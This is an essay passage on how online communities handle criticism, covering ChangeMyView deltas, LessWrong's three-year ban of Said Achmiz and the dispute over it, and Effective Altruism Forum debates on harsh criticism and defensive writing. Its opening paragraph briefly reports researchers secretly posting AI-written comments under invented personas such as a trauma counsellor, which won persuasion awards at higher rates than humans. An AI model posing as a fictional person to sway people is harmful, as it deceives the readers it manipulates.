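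The forum attracts people willing to have their views challenged, so its record can't show that deltas would work on the tutoring researcher. A delta also shows only that an argument persuaded someone, not that it was right. In 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there, some written as invented people such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, these comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate.

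### LessWrong bans a persistent critic

All of these schemes are voluntary. On an open forum, anyone can publicly question an author, and the community has to decide how much questioning an author should put up with.

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned Said Achmiz for three years. Achmiz had commented there for many years and often asked authors to define a term or give examples. He had also built websites that made the forum's writing easier to read, and Habryka says these contributions made the moderators slower to ban him.

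*Banning Said Achmiz* (Habryka, 2025) describes a pattern Habryka had seen many times, in which Achmiz would post a brief question or criticism, the post's author would write a long reply, and Achmiz would call the reply inadequate, until the author gave up. Habryka guesses that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. A critic can also leave at any moment, while readers expect the author to stay. He thinks a university department would handle this better, because a person who kept asking poor questions at seminars would lose standing. On a forum, people come and go, so few see the whole pattern.

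Habryka believes users when they tell him that LessWrong forces people to get their arguments together, and also when they say that posting is unrewarding because commenters tear apart some inessential detail. He doesn't object to blunt criticism as such, but he worries that a forum can decline into mutual flattery or into sneering. He thinks Achmiz protected LessWrong from the flattery but pushed it towards the sneering.

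The moderators had tried milder measures. They warned Achmiz, and in 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Authors could also ban him from their own posts, but Habryka says that Achmiz then criticised those who did. Habryka also didn't think authors could just ignore Achmiz, since readers might take their silence for an inability to answer. He quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that an author who doesn't answer simple requests for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant".

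Zack Davis, a long-standing contributor and a friend of Achmiz, makes the most detailed objection in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). He points out that Achmiz clarified the 2020 comment the same day, saying that anyone could supply the answer and that the author needn't reply personally. In 2023 Achmiz also wrote that people should feel free to ignore comments they considered unproductive. Davis nevertheless defends drawing some conclusion from silence, because authors who can't answer are less likely to answer than those who can. A rule against noticing this would require readers to believe something false.

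Davis is right that silence is evidence, but it can be very weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that an author has examples, and that authors with none never reply. If authors who have examples supply them 60 percent of the time, silence should lower the reader's estimate from 50 percent to 29 percent. If they are so tired of the questioner that they reply only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47 percent. If Habryka's account of how authors felt about Achmiz is right, readers could have learned very little from their silence, and readers who didn't know the history would have made too much of it.

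Davis also complains that Habryka describes Achmiz's dismissals without asking whether they were justified. In one thread, an author claimed that his explanation of yeast would let readers make cider from apples. Achmiz pointed to instructions according to which simple methods give poor results. Habryka cites this as an example of the pattern, but doesn't discuss who was right about the cider.

They also disagree about the facts. Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason for not posting. Davis confirmed that one prominent author, Duncan Sabien, had kept an essay off the site because of him, and found complaints from several others. But Scott Alexander, whom Habryka had listed as discouraged, said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz, and Jacob Falkovich, also on the list, had written in 2018 that his negative impression had turned positive. Habryka answered that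 he remembered conversations with both men. Alexander later said that he had forgotten any such conversation and basically trusted Habryka. Habryka adds that he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained.

Davis thinks the existing tools were enough, because eight users had already banned Achmiz from their own posts. In 2023, this approach also seemed a good solution to Lukas Gloor, who had called Achmiz's questions one of the most off-putting things about LessWrong. A year later, Gloor reported liking several of Achmiz's comments. Another user, commenting on the ban announcement, called the decision "a critical step backwards for this site".

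Neither side can easily measure the loss it fears most, because nobody knows what the authors who stay away would have written or which mistakes a banned critic would have caught.

### Who should bear the cost of criticism

Davis argues that authors should learn to bear blunt criticism. He regards fortitude as a skill that people can train, and thinks a site devoted to better reasoning shouldn't silence critics for the sake of those who lack it. An author who wants the truth gains from every real flaw a persistent critic finds. Vaniver, a LessWrong moderator, used to see his own toughness as a virtue but now compares it to being tall. If toughness is largely innate, as this comparison suggests, telling thin-skinned authors to toughen up will mostly drive them away.

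The value of free checking depends on how often the critic is right about something that matters. Suppose a criticism takes ten minutes to write and fifty to answer, and one in ten leads to a correction. The author then spends more than eight hours for each correction. That time could be well spent if a head teacher was about to spend a large budget on the tutoring programme, but the author does the work and the head teacher gets most of the benefit. If half the criticisms led to corrections, each correction would take the author 100 minutes.

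As a rough check on his own record, Achmiz proposed looking up his requests for examples and counting those that authors had easily answered. He expected the count to show that his questions weren't a waste of time. The count would be worth doing, but an author might have left a request unanswered either because she had no examples or because she was fed up with being asked.

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with their time and money, have had a similar argument, though not over a ban. One member complained that the community treats criticism as good in itself, and so punishes people who run projects but not their critics. She argued that answering critics feels urgent and looks virtuous, but nobody tracks the work a project's founder would otherwise have done. She said she would probably not reply to comments on her post.

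One person answered that the forum has little besides criticism to protect it from false claims. Scientific journals have peer review and Wikipedia requires sources, but a mistaken post on the forum stands until a reader takes the time to refute it. Others thought that communities criticise unknown newcomers too much and powerful people too little. One person recalled applying for money from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and having to answer worries about very unlikely harms from a small project while FTX was committing a huge fraud.

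Several members wanted criticism to be kinder. One had believed that technical excellence required harshness, and cited Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who was famous for abusive emails. He changed his mind after working with very capable people who criticised constructively. He also noted that Torvalds had apologised and changed his style. Another member doubted that kindness could solve the problem, because being wrong in public hurts even when the critic does everything right.

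Another suggestion was to ask whether a neutral person would find a criticism stronger than those that could be made of any similar project. Anything can be criticised, so an objection alone is no reason to stop. This test would have helped the tutoring seminar, because all evaluations have flaws but a missing comparison group is a more serious flaw than most.

All of this testimony comes from people who stayed on the forum. People who left, whether because criticism drove them away or because they thought it too soft, are unlikely to be there to say so.

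### Writing that leaves nothing to criticise

Fear of criticism can also change what people write before any critic has read it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this "defensive writing", meaning writing mainly to keep anyone from getting a bad impression of the writer. The writer adds caveats and displays of modesty, which give the reader more to get through. The post's author admits to doing this despite knowing the burden it puts on readers.

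Such caution can spread. If readers penalize writers for sounding confident, each writer has to sound at least as modest as the last, and newcomers who see this may conclude that publishing is dangerous. The author thinks readers should stop punishing people for confident language or gaps in their knowledge, and should ask what they can learn from a text before asking what it reveals about the writer. One commenter thought women had more to lose by dropping the modesty, because people already expect it of them.

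Caveats can also protect a claim from correction. After the seminar went badly, the tutoring researcher might avoid further criticism by writing that "it is not obvious that tutoring has no benefits for some children in some settings". No comparison with children on a waiting list could refute that, and a head teacher couldn't use it.

Modest wording isn't always defensive. Julia Minson recommends hedging because it keeps opponents talking, and an accurate hedge tells the reader how sure the writer is. Some of the forum's members worried that praising confidence would help con artists and cult leaders. The author replied that he wanted people to be confident that an idea was worth trying, which doesn't require being sure it will succeed.

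These are all impressions, and nobody in the discussion had measured how much fear of criticism changes what people write. One reader suggested an easy compromise: writers could state once, at the top, how sure they are and how much they know about the subject, and then write plainly.
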